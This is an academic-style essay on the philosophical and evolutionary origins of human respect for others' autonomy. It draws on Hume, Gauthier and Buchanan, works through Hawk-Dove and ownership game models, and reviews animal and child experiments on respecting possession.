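# The evolutionary and game-theoretic origins of human respect for others' autonomy

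## Respecting a choice and doing someone good

Respecting other people's autonomy means leaving them to run their own affairs, even when they seem to be choosing badly and one could stop them. The word "autonomy" first referred to a right that states assumed to govern themselves. The philosopher Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, dates its use in English for individual conduct to the nineteenth century. One of the first recorded examples, from 1803, concerns bank customers, who keep their autonomy because they can take their business to a rival.

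Much of the philosophical writing on the subject is about when people ought to respect one another's choices and when they may interfere, which is a separate question from where the disposition to respect choices came from. People who hold back from controlling someone weaker seem to give up something, such as land, labour, or just the satisfaction of seeing a thing done properly. A disposition that only ever left its owner worse off should not last long under natural selection, or under any process in which people copy whoever is doing well. Yet respect for others' choices is common, if patchy, so presumably it benefited those who had it, or came along with something that did.

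### Two neighbours

Two neighbours live on the shore of a lake. One is far stronger than the other and could easily impose her will on him. She is sure he should farm, but he wants to fish. She could take his land for herself, make him farm it, give him a boat, or leave him alone.

*Beneficence* is acting for what the helper judges to be another person's good. *Deference* is letting another person's choice settle what happens in their own affairs because it is their choice. *Paternalism* is overriding or steering someone's choice for what the intervener believes is that person's good.

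The words "because it is their choice" matter. If she leaves him alone because she is busy or afraid of his brothers, she has not deferred to him. Someone watching from across the lake could not tell the difference, so behaviour alone is ambiguous evidence of deference.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, by Gerald Dworkin, gives a more exact analysis of paternalism. An act is paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented, and the intervener acts only because they believe it will improve the person's welfare or otherwise promote their good. Making the neighbour farm meets all three conditions. Steering him is a less clear case. Dworkin also discusses "nudges", which arrange the options so that people tend to pick the better one but remove none of them, as when a cafeteria puts healthy food at eye level. If the stronger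 neighbour leaves a hoe and a bag of seed on the other's doorstep every morning, the other can still go fishing. Philosophers disagree about whether that counts as paternalism. An account of why people respect choices should cover gentle pressure as well as force, so the wider definition, which includes nudges, is more useful for explaining the origins of that respect.

It also matters whether she thinks he is wrong about means or ends. If he believes the lake is full of fish when it is nearly empty, stopping him corrects a mistake about means, which Dworkin's "weak" paternalist would accept. But if he knows the lake has few fish and prefers a life on the water anyway, stopping him overrules his ends, which only a "strong" paternalist would accept. A friend who just wanted him to get what he wants might stop him in the first case but would not in the second.

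### Care and respect

Darwall distinguishes care, which is concern for a person's welfare, from respect, which recognises a person's authority over their own life. In his example, parents urge their middle-aged daughter, who is back in their house, to eat her broccoli. When she was small, they could properly let her welfare guide them and give weight to her protests only as far as these bore on it. Suppose they now conclude, after careful thought, that she would be better off eating the broccoli, even allowing for how much running her own life adds to her happiness. Darwall thinks they would almost certainly be mistaken, but that they would be at fault even if they were right. Their fault is "primarily a failure of respect" because they have not recognised that she can demand, within limits, to make her own choices.

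The daughter has two ways of getting her parents to stop. She could persuade them that she will do better if she decides for herself. Like their reason for pushing the broccoli, that reason concerns her welfare, and strong enough evidence about her diet could outweigh it. Or she could tell them that it is up to her. This reason depends on her standing to make the demand, and it applies to what the parents themselves do to her, regardless of how much free choice there is in the world overall. Darwall illustrates the difference with a case in which your interfering with A would so shock B that B would stop interfering with C in exactly the same way. If autonomy were simply a good to be increased, you would have no reason on balance to prefer either outcome, since each contains one interference. But A's valid claim still gives you a reason not to interfere with A.

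If Darwall is right, making the parents more loving would not, by itself, make them stop.

Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, takes the point further with the case of Bob, a hospital patient who needs a feeding tube, understands the risks and benefits of the surgery, and refuses it. In one version, his doctor complies because he does not want the tube. But she treats his wish as one part of his good, weighs it with everything else, and tells him that she has decided against surgery. Bob objects that the decision was not hers to make. In Groll's terms, she treated his will as *substantially decisive*, meaning that it outweighed the other considerations about what was good for him. She should have treated it as *structurally decisive*, meaning that his refusal settled the matter and made further questions about his good irrelevant to what she did. A doctor can therefore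 treat a patient paternalistically even when she does exactly what he wants because he wants it. Groll contrasts Bob with Carl, who also refuses the tube but cannot understand the risks. Someone else has to decide for Carl, and the proper way to take his wishes seriously is to weigh them as part of his good.

The stronger neighbour may supply the boat because she has worked out that the man would be miserable farming when he wants to fish. That is beneficence, but her help follows his choice only while she thinks fishing is better for him. After one bad season on the lake, she will offer him the hoe again. If she supplies the boat because he has chosen to fish, she will keep supporting his fishing after a bad season unless he changes his mind.

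Groll's standard is strict, and others draw the line elsewhere. Seana Shiffrin, whom both Darwall and Groll discuss, holds that someone can be paternalistic without aiming at the other person's welfare, simply by thinking they know better about a matter that is the other's to decide. Van Oosterum names Groll, David Enoch and Parry as explicit defenders of the idea that a person's will excludes reasons about their good. In practice, people are probably less strict than these accounts. They may give a neighbour's choice great weight without ever treating it as final, and a theory of origins that explained only why they give it that weight would still explain something.

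### Whose business it is

To defer to someone's choices, people need some idea of which choices are that person's to make. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist Sen gives the example of a person who would like pink walls. On the liberal view he describes, society should let them have pink walls even if most people would prefer white. The same applies to whether they sleep on their back or their belly.

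The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy*, calls wishes like the majority's "meddling preferences". Carlsmith pictures the world as divided into spheres that properly belong to different people or groups. Property is the plainest example, and a person's own body is another. A meddling preference is about what someone else does inside their own sphere, whereas a wish that nobody should steal is about keeping the boundaries between spheres in order. The essay concerns artificial intelligence (Clippy is an imaginary machine that cares only about making paperclips), but its main example is human. Carlsmith imagines a kind and law-abiding sect whose members spend their money on paperclips and stack the boxes in their backyards. The neighbors may find this a sad waste, but by ordinary liberal standards what the members do in their own backyards is still up to them.

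Carlsmith admits that the boundaries are hard to draw. Parents have a large say over their children's lives but may not abuse them, even at home, and there is no settled theory of when something comes to belong to someone. The lake is an easy case because farming or fishing mostly affects the man who does it. If he caught all the fish that she also lived off, she would have a different kind of complaint.

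Concern for others can lead to meddling preferences at least as easily as spite can. The stronger neighbour, for example, wants the weaker one to farm because she wants him to eat. Carlsmith points out that anyone who judges the world by how much welfare, beauty or fun it contains will have views about what goes on in every backyard.

### Three tests

Her options give three tests for any account of where respect for choice came from. The account should explain why she does not take his land (*not taking what is another's*), why she does not make him farm (*not meddling for another's good*), and why, if she helps, she brings a boat rather than a plough (*helping on another's own terms*). If she leaves him alone, she neither takes nor meddles, and the question of how to help does not arise.

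Not meddling is the hardest of these to explain. Many evolutionary models of restraint begin with a contest over something. In the Hawk-Dove game, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), two individuals want the same resource, worth *V*. In biology, a player's *payoff* is the change in its fitness from the encounter, where fitness is roughly its success in leaving descendants. Hawks fight until they are injured or the other side backs down. Doves retreat at once from a Hawk. Injury lowers the payoff by *C*, so two Hawks who meet average (*V* − *C*)/2 each, which is a loss when *C* is greater than *V*. In that case, a player who meets a Hawk does better to retreat and get nothing.

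This fits the land well enough, but it is much less clear what *V* would be when she makes him farm. She has no rival claim to anything, since she does not want his fish and he keeps the harvest. One could count her satisfaction at seeing him well fed as a payoff, but satisfaction is not fitness, and one would still have to explain what she gains by it. If she gains nothing, a purely selfish player in her position would let him fish out of lack of interest, which is not deference either. Only creatures that already care how others are doing are tempted to be paternalistic. A model whose players want only resources leaves out that temptation, so it cannot explain why someone who cares about him would still leave his choices to him.

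One might get around this problem by treating his working day as a possession that he will defend as fiercely as his land. Forcing him would then risk a damaging fight, whatever her motive. The same reasoning is less likely to cover nagging or the hoe on the doorstep.

An account can also go wrong by explaining why the daughter demands to be left alone rather than why her parents back off. Almost any creature with aims of its own does better when others do not push it around, so a dislike of control is not very puzzling, and even tyrants have it. It is harder to explain why people grant freedom to others. Darwall connects the two by arguing that someone who claims freedom simply as a person presupposes an authority that other persons also have. But this concerns what the claimant is committed to, and people can make the claim for themselves while ignoring it from everyone else. There may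 also be a causal connection. Where people resist control, they can harm those who try to control them, so those who refrain may do better. That is a hypothesis about retaliation, and it needs its own evidence. People also sometimes respect those who have not demanded it. Darwall allows that people think they owe respect, including respect for wishes, to children, to people with mental disabilities and to other animals, many of whom could never press a claim as the daughter does.

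### Why a trait spread and how it works

If asked why she has never taken his land, the stronger neighbour might say that it had not crossed her mind, or that she would be ashamed. Both answers could be true, but neither would explain why people like her exist. Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011), in *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*, separate *ultimate* explanations, which concern why a behaviour exists, from *proximate* ones, which concern how it works. Shame is a proximate explanation. An ultimate one might be that ancestors of hers who took land got into feuds and left fewer children.

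The two kinds of explanation are compatible, and treating them as rivals causes a fair amount of confusion. The fact that she never thinks about revenge is not evidence against the idea that it shaped her feelings. Similarly, an experiment showing that empathy makes people more respectful would not explain why selection favoured that kind of empathy. The process need not be genetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on evolutionary games notes that "evolution" in such models can be a change in beliefs and norms over time.

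In game theory, a *repeated game* is one in which the same players meet again and again, so each can respond to what the other did before. An *evolutionarily stable strategy* is a way of behaving that, once common, no rare alternative can outcompete. Against the common strategy, the alternative either does worse than the common strategy does, or does equally well but then does worse than the common strategy in meetings with others using the alternative. A strategy can be evolutionarily stable without being kind, or even good for the group.

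### Two families of accounts

In *The moral psychology of obligation*, Tomasello (2020) returns to David Hume's eighteenth-century distinction between natural and artificial virtues. Natural virtues, such as sympathy, grow fairly directly out of human feeling, while artificial virtues, such as justice, rest on convention. Hume's main example is property, where each person is willing to leave other people's goods alone provided they leave his alone. Explanations of respect for autonomy divide in roughly the same way.

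One family of explanations traces respect for autonomy to dealings among people of roughly equal power, who can defend what they possess, retaliate when mistreated, or refuse to cooperate. Hume thought justice would not bind people when dealing with creatures too weak to make their resentment felt, and Carlsmith observes that the practical benefits of respecting boundaries often depend on broadly comparable power. In Tomasello's account, which also belongs to this family, early humans had to collaborate to eat, chose their partners and protested at bad treatment, and mutual respect grew between people who needed each other.

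The other family begins with empathic concern and theory of mind. Empathic concern is feeling for another in a way that moves one to improve their situation. Theory of mind is the ability to represent another being's desires, beliefs and intentions, including when these differ from one's own. On this view, the stronger neighbour lets him fish because she sees that he wants to and cares that he gets what he wants, whether or not he could make trouble for her.

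Someone could accept both accounts, since mutual need might explain why selection favoured the trait, and empathy how it works in the mind. Hume did not keep the two wholly separate either. Tomasello notes that a generalised sympathy for society underlies Hume's rules of property. The accounts differ most sharply over a neighbour who has nothing to withhold and cannot hit back.

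## Rough equality of power and mutual need

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagines a species of rational creatures living among humans. They are so much weaker in body and mind that they cannot resist anything people do to them or make people feel the effects of their resentment, however badly they are provoked. Hume concludes that the "laws of humanity" would bind people to give these creatures "gentle usage", but that justice would not restrain people at all. The creatures could own nothing. They would keep their belongings only by permission and hand over whatever their masters wanted.

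### Gentle usage

The argument also depends on the premise, which Hume defends in the preceding pages, that justice exists only where it is useful. Nobody claims to own the air, because there is plenty for everyone. After a shipwreck, people grab whatever will save them. A decent man stranded among ruffians picks up the nearest sword without asking whose it is. In each case, rules of property would do no good, so they don't apply. Hume reasons the same way about the weak creatures. The strong suffer no inconvenience from using their power, so rules against using it would be useless.

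A rule protecting the weaker creatures' belongings would be useless to the strong but extremely useful to the creatures themselves. Hume's argument works only if it ignores their interests, which conflicts with his view that justice gets its merit from the public good. It is more plausible as an account of where restraint comes from, because people who lose nothing by taking have little reason to establish a rule against it, whatever their victims would prefer.

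People would treat the creatures kindly but would not defer to their choices. If the man by the lake were one of them, a humane neighbour would not beat him or let him starve, and she might well build him a better house. But her humanity would not lead her to leave a decision to him when she thought she could make it better. *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* (Zagorac, 2015) describes Hume's humanity as a disinterested preference for the well-being of others, in which the stronger party always decides what that well-being is.

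For this reason Ridge (2011), in *Hume, The Circumstances of Justice, and Paternalism*, charges Hume with "an odious form of paternalism". Zagorac retells Ridge's example of travellers on an advanced spaceship who meet rational beings whose planet faces ecological collapse. The beings would live just as well on another planet, but they refuse to leave. The travellers move them anyway, believing they are doing good. Plenty of people who normally respect others' choices might do the same if everyone would otherwise die. But humanity alone would give the travellers no more reason to respect a choice about a fishing boat than one about a doomed planet, which is a problem for Hume.

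Hume may have missed this because he was thinking about property. He also imagines people who care about everyone else as much as about themselves. He says they would not mark the boundaries between their fields and would trust all their interests to one another's discretion. That seems right about the fields, but love would not stop one neighbour from forcing the other to farm, as with Darwall's parents and the broccoli. Hume even has one of these friends oppose the other's "imprudent generosity", which comes close to overruling him for his own good.

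### Animals, colonised peoples and women

Hume thinks that people plainly stand in this relation to animals, but he is more guarded about the peoples Europeans colonised. He writes that the superiority of "civilized Europeans" over "barbarous Indians" "tempted us to imagine" that the same was true of the colonised peoples, and that Europeans threw off every restraint of justice and even of humanity. Limongi (2025), in *Assimetrias de poder e fronteiras da justiça na filosofia de Hume*, takes "imagine" to leave the Europeans' opinion open to criticism, but grants that Hume asserts their superiority in his own voice.

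Whatever Hume thought of the Europeans, his description of them casts doubt on gentle usage as a protection. The duty of humanity was supposed to protect the powerless once justice no longer did, but in his own example the Europeans abandoned both. They also acted on the power they believed they had, which matters because people who respect those who can hurt them will sometimes misjudge who can.

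In many nations, Hume says, men reduce women to something like slavery and allow them no property. He thinks that men, "when united", are strong enough everywhere to maintain this, yet women are commonly able to "break the confederacy" and share in the rights of society through "insinuation, address, and charms". Hume's account is too optimistic as history, since in eighteenth-century Britain a wife's movable goods generally passed to her husband on marriage. But it is still useful because it describes how men's power could be limited. That power depends on men acting together, and each man also wants something from a particular woman that the other men cannot get for him by force.

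Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, argues that thinking about women led Hume to make a degree of equality a condition of justice. His earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* had listed only moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness as conditions. It also had a chapter on the special duties of chastity that convention imposed on women, so it was natural to ask whether women had been parties to that convention or men had agreed on it among themselves. Baier adds that children can have rights under rules that only adults made. So even if roughly equal adults invented the rules, they might protect other people too.

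Scholars dispute what it takes to make someone feel one's resentment. Limongi points out that, in Hume's psychology, sympathy passes feelings from one creature to another, so any creature that lives among people can make them feel its resentment to some degree. On that reading, no real creature is as badly off as Hume's imaginary ones, and closer contact gradually brings more real creatures under justice. It would also bring Hume much closer to explaining respect by empathy. But retaliation is the more natural reading, because Hume writes of the *effects* of resentment right after saying that the creatures cannot resist, and he lists compassion separately as the only check on how people treat them.

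### Hobbes and the two rowers

A century earlier, Thomas Hobbes had argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that nobody is strong enough to be safe, because even the weakest person can kill the strongest, either by plotting in secret or by joining with others who are in the same danger. Limongi recounts an example from Hume's essay on love and marriage, in which the women of Scythia found all their husbands drunk, chained them up and put out their eyes. Rough equality in this sense has little to do with equal physical strength. The stronger neighbour on the lake is vulnerable when she sleeps, and the man she might push around could get help from his brothers.

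Hobbes did not think that equality makes people respectful. He thought it makes them enemies, because people with equal abilities have equal hopes of getting what they want, and sometimes they want the same thing. They escape only when each gives up as much liberty as the others do and a ruler makes them keep to it. Equal vulnerability gives people a motive to want rules, then, but it does not give them the rules. (Game theorists have since worked out when people who meet repeatedly can keep to such rules without a ruler.)

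Hume argued that people can come to follow rules without a ruler or even a promise. In *Of the Origin of Justice and Property*, a chapter of the *Treatise*, he compares them to two men rowing a boat, who keep time because each does better if both do. Respect for property works the same way, and it strengthens slowly as people find out what happens when they break the rule.

Hume also explains in this chapter why people would cooperate at all. A lion has large appetites but is strong enough to satisfy them, and a sheep is weak but eats grass. Humans have many needs and few natural means of meeting them. By living together they can combine their strength, specialise, and help each other through bad luck. Hume returns to this in the *Enquiry*, where he describes justice extending from the family to several families and then to separate societies, as each finds it convenient to deal with the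 next.

Hume gives two reasons for restraint, and he does not always distinguish them. I might leave you alone because you could hurt me, or because I need you, as a rower needs his partner to keep the boat straight.

### Gauthier's bargain

The most developed modern version of the idea is David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986), part of which is in Farrelly's *Contemporary Political Theory* (2004). Gauthier wanted to show that people who don't care about one another's interests would still have reason to accept moral limits, because a rational bargain would include such limits.

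Suppose the stronger neighbour catches ten fish a day alone and the weaker one catches four, but they would catch twenty-four together with a shared net. Each person's *stake* is the gap between what they would get without the deal and the most they could take before the other walked away. She could get from ten to twenty fish and he could get from four to fourteen, so each has a stake of ten. Gauthier's principle is that the largest concession anyone makes, as a proportion of their own stake, should be as small as possible. Here each concedes half, so she gets fifteen fish and he gets nine.

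Now suppose that she has been seizing three of his four fish every day before she suggests the net. She then starts from thirteen fish and he from one, and the same principle gives her eighteen and him six. He might accept, since six is better than one. But Gauthier argues that someone in his position would not comply willingly, because the split treats the stolen fish as hers. Gauthier therefore adds a *proviso* that nobody may better their own position through dealings that leave someone else worse off than if there had been no dealings.

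In a passage quoted by the philosopher Allen Buchanan, Gauthier says the proviso gives each person "a sphere of exclusive control" by forbidding others to interfere with some of that person's activities. This is closer to deference than anything in Hume's argument. If a woman makes her neighbour farm, she gets an outcome she prefers by depriving him of one he prefers, and the proviso would arguably forbid that even if he ended up better fed.

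Gauthier's proviso forbids people to better their own position by worsening someone else's. He says it has no force among beings, however rational, who cannot expect to benefit from cooperating. People benefit from horses but do not cooperate with them. Where two parties are unequal, one of them may do best by coercing the other, and on Gauthier's theory it "would have no reason to refrain".

### Those with nothing to offer

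Buchanan attacks this way of thinking in "Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice" (1990), which Farrelly also reprints. He calls the capacity to harm others and the capacity to contribute to their projects *strategic capacities*, because a person can use either to influence someone purely selfish. Under *justice as reciprocity*, a person has rights only if they have at least one of these capacities. Under *subject-centered* justice, rights depend on something about the person, such as their needs. Buchanan thinks the first view is monstrous because someone too disabled from birth ever to contribute would have no claim to the barest support, even in a rich society. If the view covered all moral rights, as he takes Gauthier's to do, using such people to test bullets would wrong nobody.

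Buchanan's other argument is more useful for the question of origins. Whether someone can contribute depends on how other people have organized cooperation. A person with dyslexia and a mild intellectual disability may count as incompetent where everyone deals in written contracts, yet manage well among hunter-gatherers. More capable people may prefer the more complicated form of cooperation because it benefits them more. Buchanan objects that justice as reciprocity leaves no room to ask whether that choice was fair, since it considers only people who can already contribute.

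According to Lister's *Justice and Reciprocity* (2010), Brian Barry's main objection was that domination is a workable alternative to cooperation when power is very unequal, so rules that have to benefit the strong as well as the weak may be deeply unjust. According to Zagorac, Barry also pointed out that humans would be the weak ones if a species with much better technology arrived. Allan Gibbard suggested a gentler version, in which people return good treatment on principle rather than as a strategy. Barry replied that this still leaves out anyone with no benefits to return.

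Martha Nussbaum, in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), makes a similar charge against the social contract tradition from Hobbes onwards, and extends it to Hume. She argues that if justice is a scheme of cooperation among equals, it leaves out animals and people with disabilities. Limongi answers that Hume was describing the actual boundaries of justice, which could widen, and that he called men's rule over women a "severe tyranny". Nussbaum's reading fits people with severe lifelong disabilities much better than it fits women, since Hume describes women as coming to be included.

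These objections bear on two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that rough equality *justifies* respect, so that people owe it only to those who can help or hurt them. The other is that rough equality *caused* respect, because the disposition developed among people who could help or hurt one another.

Nussbaum's objection and Buchanan's point about people with disabilities challenge the justification. If it is horrible to deny rights to people who cannot contribute, then contribution is not what gives people rights, but it might still explain how the practice of respecting rights began. Barry's point about domination also bears on this causal claim. If rough equality produced respect, we would expect the strong to dominate wherever equality was missing. They often have, which is some evidence for the causal claim even though it makes the moral theory look bad.

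Buchanan's point about arrangements complicates the claim that the balance of power explains how the strong behave. If the strong can decide who gets to contribute, they partly create that balance, so one cannot treat it as fixed.

Lister defends a kind of reciprocity that would exclude far fewer people, in which duties to share fairly depend on others being willing to do their part if they can. A severely disabled person who contributes nothing shows no disrespect, unlike an able person who refuses. The principle is appealing and may match how many people feel, but it needs a separate causal explanation, because someone who only wanted a return would not care whether a partner was unable or unwilling to give one.

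Self-interest can give people some reason to protect the weak, since almost everyone is helpless as a child and most people are again in old age. Wolf (2023), in *Liberal Dependency Care Versus Subject-Centered Liberal Justice*, allows that people who cooperate would therefore have reason to guarantee care for one another, but they would have no such reason to include people who need care all their lives. Wolf compares this to private health insurance, where healthy customers pay less if high-risk people are kept out of the pool. Experiments in which people deal with powerless recipients test more directly whether real people limit their concern in this way.

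### Threat and need

It helps to separate Hume's two reasons for restraint. Suppose A is deciding how to treat B.

| | A needs something from B | A needs nothing from B |
|---|---|---|
| **B can make mistreatment costly** | Two rowers of similar strength in one boat | Two self-sufficient hermits, equally well armed |
| **B cannot make mistreatment costly** | A plantation owner and an enslaved field worker | The spaceship travellers and the people of the doomed planet |

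The rowers have the most reason to respect each other, while the travellers' only reason is kindness. The other two pairs show the separate effects of threat and need.

Plantation owners in the Americas depended on enslaved people for most of their wealth. That gave the owners a reason to keep them alive and working, but it did not lead the owners to respect their choices. If anything, needing their labour gave the owners more reason to control when they got up, where they went and whom they lived with.

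The lower left cell is only approximate, because enslaved people ran away, broke tools, worked slowly and sometimes revolted. Their owners responded with patrols and whippings, and several American states made it a crime to teach them to read. This is an ugly example of Buchanan's point about arrangements, since the strong tried to leave the people they needed with as little as possible to withhold.

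Hume's account of property in the *Treatise* leaves out forced labour. He says that rules of justice protect possessions because others can take and use them. Someone might rob a person of the advantages of their body, he thinks, but would gain nothing by it. A slaveholder cannot transfer another person's strength to himself, but he can grow rich by putting it to work. A rule that protected only goods would leave the most valuable thing many people have, their own labour, open to anyone strong enough to command it.

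Being needed protects weaker people better when the stronger party cannot get what it wants by force. A husband can compel obedience but not affection, which may be why the women in Hume's discussion do better than the "Indians". A captain can flog a crew into hauling ropes, but will find it harder to flog a pilot into giving honest advice about the rocks. In such cases the weaker person has to be willing, and can refuse without having to win a fight. Tomasello's account of early human partnership relies on this kind of need.

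Hume considers beings who can each survive and even reproduce alone, and says they would be incapable of justice and would put themselves first on every occasion. But he assumes that they never have any dealings. If two of them did meet, each could hurt the other and neither would have much to gain, so they might well keep to separate territories. They would only have to agree on which territory belonged to whom. Neither would then take the other's things or tell him how to live, but neither would have any reason to help the other, and their restraint would be caution rather than deference, at least at first.

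## Respect for what another possesses

Two hermits who could each hurt the other would need a way to settle which territory was whose. Many animals seem to follow the rule that whoever is already there keeps the territory. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (1976), the biologists Maynard Smith and Parker showed that such a rule could last among purely selfish animals.

### Fighting as owner, yielding as intruder

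In the Hawk-Dove game, two animals compete for a prize. If the prize is worth 4 (*V*) and the loser of a fight loses 10 (*C*), two Hawks who meet average −3 each. A Hawk takes the whole 4 from a Dove, while two Doves settle peacefully and average 2 each. Neither kind can take over, because a rare Hawk does well among Doves and a rare Dove among Hawks avoids their injuries. The population settles where animals play Hawk in 40 per cent of contests (*V*/*C*), and everyone averages 1.2.

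Now suppose that one animal in each contest, the owner, got there first, and the other is an intruder. Biologists use the name *bourgeois* for the strategy of fighting as owner and yielding as intruder. If every animal is the owner in half of its contests, this is what it earns against a bourgeois opponent:

| Strategy | As owner | As intruder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bourgeois** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
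| **Hawk** | 4 | −3 | 0.5 |
| **Dove** | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Once bourgeois is common, neither Hawks nor Doves can spread. Bourgeois animals never fight one another, and their average payoff is 2 rather than 1.2.

In this model, the owner is no more likely to win a fight than the intruder, and the prize is worth the same to both. Maynard Smith and Parker call a difference like ownership, which changes neither the odds nor the value of the prize, an *uncorrelated asymmetry*. Ownership settles contests only because both animals can see which one is the owner and act on it, so a rule that favoured whichever animal was standing further north would work just as well. The intruder stays away because owners fight, and it doesn't need to care about the owner or recognise any right.

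### When one side is too strong

An intruder who is strong enough does better by attacking. Let *q* be the intruder's chance of winning. Attacking an owner who fights back yields *qV* − (1 − *q*)*C* on average, and retreating yields zero, so attacking is better when *q* is greater than *C*/(*V* + *C*). Here that is 10/14, or about 0.71, so even an intruder who would win two fights in three should leave the owner alone. Maynard Smith and Parker derived the same threshold for a population in which larger animals always give way to smaller ones.

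This gives "rough equality" a fairly exact meaning. If losing cost 40 instead of 10, the threshold would rise to about 0.91, so when fights are more dangerous, the two sides can be more unequal and still leave each other's property alone. The stronger neighbour on the lake is probably past the threshold either way. If she would win 95 fights in 100, taking the weaker man's land earns her 3.3 on average with the original numbers, and in the model she has no reason to hold back.

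The weaker owner's position is worse than the threshold suggests. Even at equal odds, he loses 3 on average in a real fight, so once someone attacks he would do better to hand over the prize. In the model he fights anyway, because his strategy is fixed in advance. If he could change his mind and intruders knew it, they could take the prize from him at odds well below 0.71.

Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, found a different weakness, which is that *V* and *C* depend on how everyone else behaves. Suppose animals need a territory to breed, territories last a long time, and vacant ones are rare. If everyone respects ownership, an animal without a territory will probably never breed, so it loses almost nothing by dying in a fight. Both *C* and the threshold then fall towards zero. Grafen calls this the *desperado effect*, and it arises whenever a rule leaves some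 individuals at a disadvantage for life. A rule that favours larger adults does this, but one that favours older animals does not, since the young can expect to benefit later.

Grafen concludes that ownership can settle contests only when the outcome does not matter much to the animals. When much is at stake, owners may still win most fights, but only because good fighters have become owners. An observer could easily mistake this pattern for respect for ownership.

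Large differences in wealth can also undermine restraint between equally strong parties. *Evolutionary routes to stable ownership* (2016) models a tug-of-war between such parties, who leave each other's holdings alone but retaliate if robbed. This strategy is stable unless one party has far more than the other, in which case equal strength may not protect the richer party from being robbed by the poorer one.

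### Why owners rarely give way

The opposite of the bourgeois rule, in which owners retreat and intruders take over, is just as stable. With *V* = 4 and *C* = 10, an animal that follows it gets 4 as intruder and 0 as owner, for the same average of 2 as under the bourgeois rule. A Hawk among such animals still averages 0.5. Yet Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, knew of only two species that follow the opposite rule, a social spider and a captive fish called the goldeye.

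Maynard Smith had suggested that under the opposite rule animals would spend their lives displacing one another and have no time to breed. Kokko and colleagues tested this with a model in which owners breed until they die or another animal displaces them, while animals without territories, called *floaters*, search for vacancies or for owners to challenge. Deaths in fights change the number of floaters and vacancies, which changes the value of fighting. The rule was stable even with these effects included.

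The opposite rule, under which owners give way to intruders, was very hard to reach, though. Kokko and colleagues ran the model with 1,000 random sets of death rates, injury risks and encounter rates, each time starting with a population in which everyone always fought. Everyone went on fighting in 398 runs, and the population came to respect owners at least partly in 592. The opposite rule evolved in only 10 runs, in which owners died from causes other than fighting 44 times as fast, on average, as floaters, the animals without a territory.

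When floaters become more aggressive, more of them die, so a patient floater faces less competition for the next vacancy and waiting becomes more attractive. Owners, by contrast, have more reason to defend their territories if fighting thins out the floaters, because a territory is worth more when it is rarely challenged.

A convention can be stable even if people would rarely arrive at it. The bourgeois model explains how respect for possession could persist among humans once it was common, but an account of how it arose depends on what people did before and on details such as how often land fell vacant.

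### Butterflies and monkeys

The best-known test involved the speckled wood butterfly, whose males perch in patches of sunlight on the forest floor and wait for females. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, describe how the biologist Nick Davies netted the male that held a patch, waited for another to move in, and released the first. The newcomer won every time, after a brief flight. A few minutes' occupation seemed enough to give it the owner's advantage.

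Grafen thought the bourgeois rule might really hold in this case, because sunspots come and go within hours and a male without one can soon find another. Sunspots are still worth having. Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007), in *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, put a resident and a non-resident male in a large enclosure with a single sunspot and found that residents got about twice as many matings.

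Later work contradicted Davies. In *Residency effects in animal contests*, Kemp and Wiklund concluded that residency is not an arbitrary cue that settles these contests. Kokko and colleagues report that Kemp and Wiklund's experiments suggested that more aggressive males accumulate as residents, and that the butterflies always started fighting at once, which would not be expected if intruders respected ownership. Leimar and McNamara add that in the field, a male who temporarily leaves his sunspot usually wins it back from whoever has moved in. They think owners generally win because they are stronger or want the place more.

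Other cases fit the model better. Male swallowtail butterflies hold hilltops, and a male that arrives at an occupied one normally leaves at once. Maynard Smith and Parker report an experiment in which Gilbert let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days for two weeks, keeping each in the dark in between. When he released both on the same day, they had a long and damaging fight, presumably because each was behaving as the owner. Hans Kummer let one male hamadryas baboon form a bond with an unfamiliar female while a second male watched. The second did not challenge the first, and when Kummer reversed their roles with another female, the first did not challenge the second. A difference in strength does not easily explain both results.

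Kummer and Marina Cords's later study of long-tailed macaques is more relevant to unequal neighbours because some of the animals were dominant over others. Kanngiesser, Rossano and colleagues (2020) report in *Children, but not great apes, respect ownership* that dominant macaques left a subordinate's food container alone if the subordinate could carry it, but not if it was fixed in place. The dominant macaques might have been respecting a clearer sign of possession, or it might not have been worth the effort to chase an animal that could run off with its food.

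Sherratt and Mesterton-Gibbons review this field in *The evolution of respect for property* (2015). Kanngiesser and colleagues cite the review as support for models in which respect develops without institutions or punishment, and for the idea that humans and other animals share a sense of ownership, though they doubt that idea. In the primate studies, the possessor was holding the food or close to it, so it could fight back or get away. Kanngiesser and colleagues call this *possession* and reserve *ownership* for a set of norms that people recognise and follow even when the owner is absent.

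### Apes, children and food on trays

To separate the two, Kanngiesser and colleagues built an apparatus that let one animal take food from another without physical contact. They tested eight chimpanzees and seven bonobos at Leipzig Zoo, in fourteen pairs. The apes in each pair sat in separate rooms on either side of the apparatus. Each worked for two pieces of food, wrapped in its own colour of paper, by pushing them along clear tubes until they dropped onto trays. Either ape could then pull in any of the trays. In some trials both had access at once, and in others one had to wait 45 seconds, long enough for its partner to take everything.

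The apes took no notice of who had worked for what. About half of the food they pulled in was their own, as expected by chance. When one ape had access first, it took all four pieces in 95 per cent of chimpanzee trials and 85 per cent of bonobo trials.

Kanngiesser and colleagues then gave 28 four-year-olds from a German city a similar apparatus, with gummy bears in colour-marked containers. The experimenters didn't use words like "yours", to avoid suggesting an answer. Over 90 per cent of what the children pulled in was their own, whether or not they had to wait. A child with first access took everything in only 4 per cent of trials. Children took something of their partner's in 32 of the 224 trials, and gave it back in 18 of those.

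The children nearly always took their own two containers. A wish to share equally doesn't explain this, because each child had worked for two sweets and any two containers would have given them equal shares. Their remarks also point to a concern with ownership, since about 60 per cent of the relevant ones were about whose sweets were whose and almost none were about fairness.

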